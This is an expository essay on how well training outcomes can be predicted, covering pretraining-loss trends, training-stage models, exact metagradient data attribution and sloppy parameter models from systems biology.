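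Recent figures from OpenAI show how far a trend can shift. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own program code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Extending the first line for nine months would have predicted a fall of 0.017, while the second line gives 0.117.

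These lines show loss over time, while a scaling law relates loss to computation, so the break does not refute any particular law. But under a fixed law, the yearly fall in loss would normally get smaller, because when computation grows by the same factor every year, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by the same percentage every year. A sevenfold acceleration suggests that computation grew much faster than before, that better methods changed the law's constants, or that something went wrong with the measurement.

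OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and less to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) similarly proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. A chart of loss against release date cannot show whether the acceleration came mostly from the extra computation or from the research. The old law might still hold if it came mostly from computation, but if it came mostly from research, someone relying on the old constants would have predicted the wrong loss.

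A measurement problem is a less likely explanation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the average loss per token. But that change came with GPT-4o, well before 2026. He also notes that the code sample was small, and thinks the shape of the curve could be an artefact but doubts it.

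### Equal loss, different abilities

Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would leave out much of a model's behaviour. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, as Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. These include a score on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

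| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss but very different scores, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3. Like the output of the two-weight network, loss is insufficient here, because two models can have the same value and still differ in what we want to predict. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning, which a law with pretraining loss as its only variable cannot represent.

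Kaplan considers loss a good predictor of a model's general strength straight after pretraining, but knowing a model's general strength is not the same as knowing its behaviours. According to OpenAI, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could reason usefully in written steps, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI can therefore plan to reach a certain loss without knowing what the resulting model will be able to do.

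### Stages of training across seeds

Where no one can derive equations for the summaries, researchers can fit a statistical model to many runs. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave an early example in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. They trained small networks from 40 seeds on each of several tasks and calculated 14 summaries of the weights throughout training, such as their average size and spread. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each run passes through a few unseen stages and that the probability of each next stage depends only on the current one. This is a statistical form of closure, since the current stage determines only the probabilities of what follows.

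One task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks often memorise the training examples for this task long before they can answer new ones, a delay known as grokking. All runs had the same first and last stages. The fastest runs went directly from one to the other, while slower runs passed through one or two extra stages, which Hu and colleagues call detours. On the direct route, the overall size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations after the first stage. On the slower routes, it fell by too little (0.59) or too much (2.08).

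By contrast, all 40 runs of an 18-layer image network on the CIFAR-100 photographs went through the same stages in the same order. Runs can do this and still end at different weights. When Hu and colleagues removed two components that stabilise training, the runs split between two paths. Runs on one path took about 3,500 steps on average to reach the chosen accuracy, while those on the other took about 7,300.

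Hu and colleagues then related the share of time each run spent in each stage to how long the run took to learn the task. These shares accounted for 98% of the variation in learning time between seeds in the addition task and 91% in the unstable image network, but only 9% in the stable one, where the runs took nearly the same route through the stages. The high figures are not forecasts, because Hu and colleagues calculated the shares from completed runs, and a slow run will have spent longer in whichever stage delayed it.

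The fit also does not show that a detour causes the delay, since the stages and the delay could both result from something else. Interventions give better evidence. Hu and colleagues added a component called layer normalisation to the addition network and reduced the batch size. The network then learned about 30 times faster, and training followed the same route for every seed. Because they made both changes together, the result does not show how much each contributed. They also cite experiments in which Liu and others controlled the size of the weights directly, which removed grokking on some tasks and produced it on others. The size of the weights is therefore a plausible causal variable for when a network starts to generalise, which is a behaviour and not just a loss.

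Fitting such a model needs many complete runs, which Hu and colleagues say may be infeasible for very large networks. They suggested testing whether a model of training fitted to one kind of network would work for another of a different size. They also found that the routes separate early, so a company might briefly train a few seeds, compare them, and drop unstable settings before doing full runs. Jiménez-González and colleagues, who used a single number per step to detect chaos in 2026, also needed finished runs. Wang and colleagues need only the starting values of their 15 quantities, but they have to know beforehand that no unit will switch on or off during training.

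## How far exact derivatives through a training run can predict the effect of data

A developer who has no reliable summary quantities can still work from the training code. The code is a long chain of arithmetic, and calculus gives the rate at which the final result responds to a change at any step. If the company with the medical assistant knew how the loss on a dosing question responds to each training document, it could predict the effect of removing any group of documents by adding up those responses. Researchers can now calculate these rates exactly for some training runs. How well the rates predict the effect of an actual removal depends on the length of the run and the amount of data removed.

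### From data weights to a prediction

Write w for the list of multipliers that Ilyas and Engstrom attach to the training examples, or data weights for short. Every data weight is 1 in the original run, and setting w_i to 0 removes example i. With the seed and settings fixed, the measured behaviour depends only on w:

f(w) = φ(network trained with data weights w).

Write f(1) for the result of the original run. The first-order estimate for any other data weights is

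f(w) ≈ f(1) + ∇f(1) · (w − 1).

The list ∇f(1) has one entry per example, which is the rate at which the behaviour changes as that example's data weight rises. Statisticians call this list the influence function. It is also a metagradient, because the data weights are chosen before training. For a removed example, w_i − 1 is −1, so the estimate, which is a linear approximation of f around 1, subtracts the entries of all the removed examples from f(1).

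### Carrying the derivative backwards

A network with one weight θ shows how the calculation works. The weight starts at 0, and three training examples pull it towards 4, 8 and 1 in turn. Each step closes half the gap to that example's target c_i, multiplied by the data weight:

θ_i = θ_{i−1} − ½ · w_i · (θ_{i−1} − c_i).

With every data weight at 1, θ moves from 0 to 2, then to 5, then down to 3. The measured behaviour is the final value, 3. The calculation runs from the last step to the first and tracks one number, the sensitivity of the final value to θ at that point.

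1. After the last step, the sensitivity is 1.
2. The third example moved θ by −2, so its influence is −2 × 1 = −2. Its step also halved any earlier difference in θ, so the sensitivity before it is ½.
3. The second example moved θ by 3, so its influence is 3 × ½ = 1.5. The sensitivity falls to ¼.
4. The first example moved θ by 2, so its influence is 2 × ¼ = 0.5.

The estimate for removing the first example is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, which matches retraining exactly, as do the estimates for removing either of the others alone. But the estimate for removing the first two together is 1, while retraining gives 0.5, because the effect of each depends on whether the other is present. For removing all three, the influences add up to zero, so the estimate is still 3, but without any training the weight stays at 0.

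In a real network, the sensitivity is a list with an entry for each weight and running average in the training state. For plain gradient descent, each backward step multiplies the sensitivity by I − ηH, the matrix that also determines how small differences grow. The main practical problem is memory, because the calculation needs the training states in reverse order. A model with a billion weights, trained with Adam, has about 12 gigabytes of state at each step, so storing 100,000 steps would take 1.2 million gigabytes.

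*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solved this with an algorithm called REPLAY. It saves a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of the training, which works only if training is deterministic. If it splits a run of T steps into k segments, each segment into k smaller ones, and so on, it stores about k · log_k(T) states and does the work of 1 + log_k(T) training runs. With k = 10 and T = 100,000, it stores about 50 states and does the work of six runs.

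Ilyas and Engstrom put the computation needed for a metagradient at three to five times that of training the model. A company that wants to know the effect of a single removal of data would use less computation by retraining without that data. But one metagradient can be used to predict how any possible removal would affect a given behaviour, so it starts to save computation after about five removals. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, a paper from October 2026, describes exact metagradients as available for moderate-sized models and datasets, which does not include the largest language models.

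### One run or the average of many

A metagradient describes one training run with a fixed seed. Researchers can use it to answer questions about an existing model, such as whether certain forum posts led the model to recommend a particular dose.

A company choosing data for its next model wants to know the data's average effect over many seeds, because that model will have a new seed. Ilyas and Engstrom note that a perfect method for single runs would also give this average, since a developer could average its predictions over seeds. This requires computing a new metagradient for each seed, and the number of seeds needed depends on how much the influences differ between runs. A method that predicts the average perfectly may still be unreliable for any particular model.

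### Training that responds smoothly

An exact derivative can still give a useless prediction. In the double-well example, a run that starts just to the right of the ridge settles at 1. Once it has settled, a change in the start too small to cross the ridge hardly affects the end, so the derivative is almost zero. The first-order estimate therefore predicts that starting just to the left of the ridge would make almost no difference, but that run settles in the other valley.

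The estimate works only if small changes in the data weights change the derivative only slightly. Engstrom and colleagues call training with this property metasmooth. They found that standard training recipes often lack it, and that the resulting metagradients were often infinite or unhelpful for improving the training setup.

Their test for smoothness takes three training runs, one on the original data, one on data shifted slightly in a random direction, and one on data shifted twice as far in that direction. The score compares how each of the network's weights moves in the two halves of the shift. It is 1 if every weight keeps moving the same way and −1 if every weight reverses. For a nine-layer image network, ResNet-9, the score rose when they widened the layers and scaled down the final output. It also rose when they put batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network,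 before each activation function instead of after it. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones.

With these changes, the predictions describe a modified training map. That is fine for a company willing to train its model in the modified way, but it doesn't explain a model already trained in the usual way.

Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest a simpler remedy: train normally for a few hundred steps and differentiate only the steps that follow. This fits the evidence from Kwok and colleagues that training is most sensitive at the very beginning, but the resulting derivatives leave out the effect of the documents used in those early steps.

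### Removing one per cent of the data

Ilyas and Engstrom tested their method, MAGIC, by removing a random 1% of the training examples and retraining with the same seed. They repeated this for many different sets, then calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the predicted and observed results.

MAGIC was tested on a ResNet-9 trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 600 steps. Its LDS was 0.96, against about 0.25 for the best existing methods. It was also tested on Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about two billion weights, fine-tuned on roughly 300,000 examples of instructions and answers. There MAGIC reached 0.97 in predicting the loss on general-knowledge questions, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. Those methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, save computation by approximating the influence function from a simplified model of the network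 instead of following every update.

The LDS compares only rankings, so a method that overstated every effect tenfold could still score 1. But MAGIC's predictions also matched the actual losses in size.

Predictions become less accurate as more data is removed, because the tangent line moves away from the curve. How fast accuracy falls depends on the task. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ResNet-9 test with ten seeds and 500 test images. The LDS was 0.91 for removing 1% of the data and 0.78 for removing 5%. For a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on short stories, it was above 0.99 at both removal sizes.

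Chen and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of backward passes. Separate influences for 500 test questions take 500 passes, each at the cost of several training runs. But differentiation is linear, so one pass can give the exact influences for any weighted sum of the questions. If the company cares only about the average loss on 500 dosing questions, a single pass is enough. To estimate the influences for each question separately, Chen and colleagues measured a small number of well-chosen sums and reconstructed the rest. With 500 questions and 1% of the data removed, their better method for predicting removals had these scores:

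| Network | 50 passes | 100 passes | All 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Language model | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |

A tenth of the computation gave well under half the LDS. Another method from the same paper reproduced the table of influences more closely but predicted the effects of removing training data less accurately. The two measures can disagree because a few questions with very large influences dominate the total error in the table, while the LDS weights every question equally.

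### A full pretraining run

The successes so far come from short runs and fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. The models had 86 million and 152 million weights, and their training data was half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The training problems included multiplying and then adding, but the 200 test problems used an order missing from training, such as adding 45 to 7 and then multiplying by 3. Models trained without the arithmetic solved none of the test problems.

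One 86-million-weight model took 30,518 steps to train. As Lee and colleagues carried the derivative backwards, its size grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run, that comes to

1.004^30,518 ≈ 10^53 to 1.005^30,518 ≈ 10^66.

The usual 32-bit floating-point format can store numbers up to about 3.4 × 10^38. A derivative that started at size 1 would pass this limit after 18,000 to 22,000 backward steps, so the data in the first 27% to 42% of training would have no usable scores. In the actual run, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

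A 64-bit format allows numbers up to about 10^308 and would prevent the overflow, but it would not make the scores useful, because removing some text cannot change the loss by anything like 10^53. A slope that steep can describe the effect of only minute changes in a data weight, but removing an example changes its weight by 1. The growth corresponds to a small positive Lyapunov exponent, about 0.004 to 0.005 per step.

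Lee and colleagues then capped the size of the derivative at each backward step. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. They used 12 removal sets per seed, so a 95% interval around 0.217 runs from about −0.4 to 0.7. The true correlation could therefore be moderate, but is unlikely to be close to MAGIC's scores in shorter runs.

They had much better results with short windows. For each window, they took a saved copy of the 152-million-weight model, trained it for another 100 steps on new data, and calculated influences for those steps only. They scored blocks of 512 tokens and checked the scores by removing 1% of the blocks at random, 48 times per window.

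| Stage at start of window | Test problems solved | Median LDS | Typical effect on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.08% |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.22% |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 1.1% |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 1.1% |

The last column gives the standard deviation of the change in loss as a share of the loss. The method ranked very small effects almost perfectly, but it did worst just as the skill was appearing. It also predicted loss rather than the number of problems solved, and that number changed little within the windows Lee and colleagues checked.

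A comparison method checked only whether a block's gradient at the start of the window pointed the same way as the gradient for the test problems. It rated arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, which seems sensible, but its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21, while MAGIC's was between 0.57 and 0.99 on the same removals.

Exact derivatives failed to predict the effect of data over longer windows. For the 86-million-weight model with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Overflow was probably not the cause, because at 0.5% per step the derivative grows only about sevenfold in 400 steps. The linear approximation became inaccurate long before the derivatives became too large to store.

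Batch size complicates this result. Lee and colleagues often kept the amount of data fixed across tests, so smaller batches also meant more steps. The LDS fell to 0.08 with 64 blocks per step, but a 100-step window with 128 blocks per step scored 0.85. They did not test the 86-million-weight model over a 100-step window with 512 blocks per step, which would separate the effects of batch size and step count, and they do not name either as the main cause. 400 steps is not a general limit, since MAGIC worked over 600 steps for ResNet-9.

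The scores also depend on the training recipe. Adam divides each step by a square root, whose slope becomes infinite at zero, so researchers add a small constant under the root. Without the constant, the scores in Lee and colleagues' windows were not finite. A constant of 0.000001 gave an LDS of 0.96 in one window. With a constant of 0.0001 or more, full runs showed no trace of the skill. Lee and colleagues found no setting that both preserved learning and gave stable scores for a full run.

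### Learning rate and distance to the end

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies related methods that estimate the effect of leaving one example out of one training step. Many of these methods assume plain gradient descent even when the developer used AdamW, a common version of Adam. For GPT-2, an older language model, using the right update rule raised the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate tested. Exact code therefore helps, provided that the method uses the update rule in that code.

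Much of the remaining error came from the tangent-line approximation. For a simple network trained on MNIST digits, the correlation was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 0.21 at 0.001. For examples used just before the end of training, it was close to 1 at every learning rate, because few steps remained to change their effects. For Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, the correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.67 and was again highest at the lowest learning rate.

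These figures support the pattern in the arithmetic models, where predictions were best over short stretches of training, but they do not measure the accuracy of exact metagradients, because Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error that needs no retraining. On small image networks, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error, so it could help a developer decide which predictions to trust.

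### Single blocks and families of data

Even accurate scores may apply only to the run that produced them. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in windows that differed only in batch size, optimiser or damping (the constant under Adam's square root). The rank correlations between these scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, and those between runs with different seeds ranged from 0.00 to 0.08. A block among the most helpful 5% in one run was about as likely as any other block to be in the top 5% in another.

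Finding the average effect of a single block therefore takes a lot of compute. If the true correlation between two seeds is 0.05, a developer has to average the scores from about 76 seeds to get a result that correlates at 0.8 with the average from another 76. Each metagradient takes as much compute as three to five training runs, so 76 of them take as much as 230 to 380 runs. If the true correlation is zero, no amount of averaging will reveal a shared ranking.

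Larger groups of data gave more consistent results. Lee and colleagues wrote their arithmetic data in four families. For the problem "start with 17, multiply by 2, add 6", a worked example sets out each step in the format of the test, a verbal procedure explains the steps in English, and a code trace presents them as a short program. Primitive facts are unconnected calculations such as 88 × 2 = 176.

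While the skill was appearing, worked examples and primitive facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common as expected among both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%. Web text was less than a quarter as common as expected. Patterns were similar with other seeds, batch sizes and optimisers.

A family is therefore a better candidate for a causal variable than a single block, because a developer can choose how much of it to include and its pattern of influence carries over to new runs. But the scores show only that the loss is sensitive to these families, not whether adding more of one would help. The effects of helpful and harmful blocks largely cancelled out, and the average score within each family was small and changed sign between windows.

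### Removing a whole family

To find the net effect of each family, Lee and colleagues removed it and retrained. They started from the point where the larger model could solve 17 test problems, removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks, and trained on the rest for eight passes. They used three seeds for each family and compared the results with those from removing 3,200 blocks at random.

| Removed | Problems solved (of 200) | Difference from random removal |
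|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 | −148 |
| Primitive facts | 126 | −22 |
| Code traces | 139 | −9 |
| Verbal procedures | 143.7 | −4.3 |
| Web text | 163 | +15 |

Removing the worked examples eliminated the skill, which would have been hard to predict from the small average scores in the 100-step windows. Part of the effect may come from the format, since only the worked examples look like the test. The gain from removing web text is also hard to interpret, because the removal raised the share of arithmetic from 50% to 57%, and either change could have caused the gain.

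The four arithmetic families ranked in the same order by the effect of removing them as by their shares among the most helpful blocks. This would happen by chance one time in 24, but the order was the same in the smaller model, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The sizes of the effects did not match the shares, however. Worked examples and primitive facts had similar shares, at 2.64 and 2.14 times the expected level, but the model solved 148 fewer problems without worked examples and 22 fewer without primitive facts. A developer could use the shares to decide which family to test first, but not to predict how much removing it would matter.

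Short windows also leave out all the training before them. Lee and colleagues pretrained one small model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model pretrained on code solved 130 test problems, and the one pretrained on web text solved 26. Influence scores within the arithmetic phase were almost perfect for both models, with an LDS above 0.99, but they could not be used to measure the effect of pretraining because each window started after it.

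### Adding curvature, or taking small steps

Adding terms for curvature, which capture how examples affect each other, can help predict the effect of larger removals. Calculating these terms directly is impractical for large data sets, since a million examples form about 500 billion pairs. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) describes a method that avoids listing the pairs. It repeats training while varying all the data weights together in a random direction, and records the slope, curvature and higher terms along that direction. Combining the results from many random directions can predict the effect of removing any small group of examples, and the developer need not choose the behaviour in advance.

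Gunn proved that the error can be made as small as desired if training is "stable", meaning the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. He tested this on microgpt, a tiny language model that learns to produce names. He removed all 18 names containing the letter x and predicted the loss on "max". The straight-line estimate was poor, and adding higher-order terms improved it.

The method still needs a lot of computation, because each direction takes at least one training run, and Gunn used 500. With the constants in his proof, a precision setting of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure require about 60,000 directions, although fewer may be enough in practice. The guarantee also weakens as the terms grow, and would be worthless for a run like the long 86-million-weight one, where even the slope was too large to store.

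Engstrom and colleagues instead make a small change to the data in the direction the metagradient indicates, train again, and calculate a new metagradient. Because each round includes a real training run, errors in the tangent-line approximation do not build up unnoticed. The method raised Gemma-2B's accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks from 35.2% to 36.7%. When they used it to corrupt a small part of an image data set, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to 78%. A company could find better training data this way without a model that predicts the effect of a large change.

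Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model produces its own training examples. Removing an early answer can change its later answers, so there is no fixed list of examples to weight. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports that attribution could identify which training steps taught a behaviour but not which of the model's answers did. Drawing a new sample of answers from the same model reversed the conclusion.

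## What sloppy models in systems biology show about parameters and prediction

Influence scores for single blocks of training data changed almost completely from one run to the next, but the pattern for whole families of data stayed much the same. Perhaps a network's behaviour depends on a few combinations of the many quantities involved in training, and a developer could predict it without tracking the rest. Systems biologists, who model the chemistry of living cells, have explored a similar idea for more than twenty years. Their models contain dozens of parameters that nobody can measure well, yet some of the models' predictions are correct.

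### A cell model with 48 unknown numbers

*The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks* (Brown, Hill and colleagues, 2004) models how a line of rat tumour cells responds to two growth factors, proteins that carry signals between cells. Epidermal growth factor (EGF) makes the cells divide, and prolonged treatment with nerve growth factor (NGF) turns them into nerve cells. Both signals pass along the same chain of proteins inside the cell, in which Ras activates Raf, Raf activates Mek, and Mek activates Erk. EGF switches Erk on briefly, while NGF keeps it on. The model also has two side branches. The one through the protein PI3K can weaken the signal, and the one through Rap1 can strengthen it.

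Each reaction contributes a term to the equations. Raf, for example, activates Mek at the rate

k · [Raf] · [Mek] / (K + [Mek]),

where the brackets stand for the concentrations of active Raf and inactive Mek. The constant k sets the top speed of the reaction, and K is the concentration of Mek at which it runs at half that speed. A similar term describes deactivation, and the difference between the two gives the rate of change of active Mek. Doing this for every protein produced 28 equations with 48 rate constants. Precise values were largely unavailable, and a value from a test tube may be wrong inside a cell.

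Brown and colleagues fitted the model to 68 measurements of protein activity over time. They sampled sets of rate constants at random, favouring those that matched the data, and kept 704 independent sets rather than a single best fit. They then ran the model with each set. Where all the sets gave similar forecasts, the data were enough to determine the prediction even though the constants remained uncertain.

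Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues reported in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007) that the 95% range for each of the 48 constants still spanned more than a factor of 50. But the model made some tight predictions, including about interventions. Brown and colleagues had expected that blocking PI3K might make EGF switch Erk on permanently and turn the cells into nerve cells. The model predicted that this would not happen, and they confirmed the prediction by blocking PI3K with a drug.

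That result contradicted the researchers' own expectation, which makes it a fair test, although they compared only the general shape of the response. The predicted effect was also small, and removing the PI3K branch from the model altogether made the fit only about 30% worse. The model also predicted large changes from blocking Ras and Rap1, and these predictions agreed with experiments that another group had already published.

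A reaction between two proteins shows how this is possible. The proteins bind at one rate and separate at another. If the cell responds only to the ratio of the two rates, doubling both doesn't change its behaviour. Data on that behaviour can therefore determine the ratio without determining either rate.

### The Fisher information matrix

To find such combinations in a larger model, researchers calculate the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to each combination of its parameters. If the predictions are y_1, y_2 and so on, the parameters are θ_1, θ_2 and so on, and every measurement has an independent error of standard deviation σ, the entry for parameters j and k is

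F_jk = (1/σ²) · Σ_i (∂y_i/∂θ_j) · (∂y_i/∂θ_k).

The eigenvectors of this matrix are combinations of parameters with independent effects on the predictions. Each eigenvalue is the squared change in the predictions, in units of σ, divided by the squared length of a small move along its eigenvector. A sloppy model has a few combinations with large eigenvalues, called stiff, and many with tiny ones, called sloppy.

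Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, use a sum of decaying exponentials as their standard example. Take two radioactive substances that decay at rates 1 and 1.2, and suppose that a detector measures only their total:

y(t) = e^(−θ_1·t) + e^(−θ_2·t).

The derivative of the total with respect to either rate is −t · e^(−θt). For measurements at times 1 and 2, with σ set to 1 for now, the matrix is

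```
0.209   0.160
0.160   0.124
```

and its eigenvalues are about 0.332 and 0.00066, a ratio of about 500. The stiff combination is 0.79·θ_1 + 0.61·θ_2, which is close to the overall speed of decay. The sloppy combination is 0.61·θ_1 − 0.79·θ_2, which is close to the gap between the two rates. The table shows two moves of the same length, one close to each direction.

| Rates | Total at time 1 | Total at time 2 |
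|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 1.20 (original) | 0.669 | 0.226 |
| 1.08 and 1.26 (both faster) | 0.623 | 0.196 |
| 1.06 and 1.12 (closer together) | 0.673 | 0.226 |

Suppose the detector has an error of 0.01. To a linear approximation, the two measurements leave each rate uncertain by about 25%. But they predict the total at time 1.5 to within 2%, because that total depends almost entirely on the stiff combination.

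The same measurements are much less useful for predicting how much will remain at time 1 if someone removes the second substance. That amount depends on θ_1 alone, so the forecast is uncertain by about 24%. Transtrum and colleagues explain that poorly known parameters do not harm a prediction as long as it depends on the same stiff parameter combinations as the data. An intervention can violate this condition even when the model's equations are exactly right.

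### Seventeen models from the literature

Gutenkunst and colleagues checked whether the growth-factor model was unusual. They collected 17 published models of daily rhythms, metabolism, cell division and signalling, each with about ten to more than two hundred parameters. For each model, they calculated how small percentage changes in the parameters would affect the concentrations of all the substances over time.

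Every model was sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. Because eigenvalues measure squared changes, a modeller could change the parameters more than a thousand times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest with the same effect on the model's behaviour. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so no clear gap separated the parameter combinations that mattered from those that didn't. Most combinations also mixed many parameters.

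More data of the same kind did not help much. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated the effect of fitting each model to 100 times as many data points as it had parameters, with each data point accurate to 10%. Many parameters in most of the models still remained uncertain by more than 100%.

Gutenkunst and colleagues tested whether biologists could instead measure each rate constant directly. They used the forecast about blocking PI3K, which depends on 24 of the 48 constants. To match the precision of the original fit, experimenters would have to measure all 24 to within about 25%. For about 18 of the 24, the forecast would become useless if that one constant were known only to within a factor of a thousand, even with the other 23 measured. Yet every constant would be better known than it was after the original fit.

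In the two-substance example, if someone measured the first rate exactly and the second separately, with the same 26% uncertainty that the joint fit leaves, the forecast for time 1.5 would be uncertain by about 20% instead of 2%. The joint fit predicts better because an error in one rate comes with an opposite error in the other, and the two nearly cancel. Separate measurements don't link the errors this way. How useful it is to know a parameter therefore depends on what else the modeller knows, and measuring each parameter directly can be the least efficient way to predict the system's behaviour.

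### Thin sets of predictions and simpler models

Another way to see sloppiness is to plot the predictions instead of the parameters. Each choice of parameters gives a list of predictions, which is a point in a space with one dimension per measurement. All possible choices trace out a surface. Transtrum and colleagues report that for sloppy models this surface resembles a ribbon, long in one direction, narrower in the next, much thinner in the one after that, and so on, which they call a hyper-ribbon. It has this shape partly because the predictions usually vary smoothly over time, so fixing them at a few moments leaves them little room to vary in between.

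The ribbon's shape matters because eigenvalues alone can mislead. They change if a modeller switches the units of one rate from per second to per millisecond, even though the model's predictions stay the same. The ribbon's widths do not depend on such choices.

The edges of the ribbon correspond to simpler models. In the two-substance example, one edge contains the models in which both substances decay at the same rate. A single rate of 1.095 gives totals of 0.669 and 0.224, which a detector with an error of 0.01 could not distinguish from the true values of 0.669 and 0.226. So a one-parameter model can replace the two-parameter model for predicting the total. But if someone removes the second substance, the simpler model predicts that 0.334 will remain at time 1, which is 9% below the true figure of 0.368.

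Transtrum and colleagues describe a systematic version of this procedure:

1. Find the combination of parameters that affects the predictions least.
2. Follow it across the ribbon to an edge, where some parameters typically reach zero or infinity.
3. Write down the simpler model that applies at the edge.
4. Refit the remaining parameters to the original model's behaviour.

Each round removes one parameter. In the reaction between Raf and Mek, for instance, k and K can both become very large while their ratio stays fixed. The rate then becomes (k/K) · [Raf] · [Mek], which has one constant instead of two. Repeating the procedure reduced the growth-factor model from 48 parameters to 12, and from 29 equations (by the paper's count) to 6. The reduced model fitted the same data and made the same predictions as the original. One of its 12 parameters is an explicit combination of seven original constants,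 so a biologist can still work out the effect of a drug that changes one of the seven. This is an advantage over a summary that only fits the data.

Physics has many simple theories that hold despite complicated details underneath. Machta and others used the Fisher information matrix to explain some of them in 2013, as Transtrum and colleagues recount. In one model, particles hop between neighbouring sites, with a separate probability for each kind of hop. After one step, every probability affects where the particles are. After many steps, only the number of particles, their average drift and the rate at which they spread still matter, and these are the quantities in the ordinary equation for diffusion. This happens because the total distance a particle travels is a sum of independent hops. The lopsidedness of that total's distribution shrinks with the square root of the number of hops, so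 after 100 hops it is a tenth of what it was after one. Machta and others found the same pattern in a model of a magnet viewed from far away.

Transtrum and colleagues speculate that sloppiness is why science is possible. The hopping model gives limited support to the hope that sloppiness also makes a simple theory of training possible, because its hops are independent, whereas each training step depends on the weights left by earlier steps, and a tiny initial difference can grow. A simple theory might still exist for a different reason, such as the closure that holds for a few small networks.

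### How far sloppiness depends on the experiment

Critics have objected that sloppiness may reflect the choice of experiments more than the cell. *Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design* (Apgar, Witmer and colleagues, 2010) calculated, for the same growth-factor model, that a small set of well-chosen, complementary experiments would leave no small eigenvalues, so biologists could estimate all the constants. *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design* (Hagen, White and Tidor, 2013) followed up with a method for choosing such experiments and tested it with simulated data from a model of the same pathway.

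In the two-substance example, one extra measurement of a different kind removes most of the sloppiness. If the detector also measures the first substance on its own at time 1, the ratio of the eigenvalues falls from about 500 to about 11.

Sloppiness also differs from unidentifiability, because a model can be sloppy even when enough data would determine every parameter. A parameter is unidentifiable if a given kind of data could never determine it, however precise the data were. For example, if one substance decays by two routes with rates a and b, the amount left is e^(−(a+b)t). Measuring that amount can only determine the sum a + b, so the matrix has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. In the two-substance example, the small eigenvalue is not zero, and repeating both measurements about 500 times would determine the gap between the rates as precisely as a single pair determines their overall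 speed.

*Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"* attributes part of Apgar and colleagues' improvement to a much larger number of effective data points. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, raise a more serious problem. Every model of a cell leaves things out, and different experiments involve different mechanisms. Complementary experiments may therefore make the omitted details matter, and then the model no longer fits. Transtrum and colleagues add that finding every constant may be wasted effort. Measuring how fast ink spreads in a glass of water, for example, is far easier than measuring all the properties of a water molecule to predict it.

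The critics are right that sloppiness depends on the questions asked of a model as well as on the model itself. Gutenkunst and colleagues had already accepted that experiments designed to isolate each parameter would not give a sloppy result. The argument about omitted mechanisms is strong for cells but hardly applies to training, because the training code includes every mechanism.

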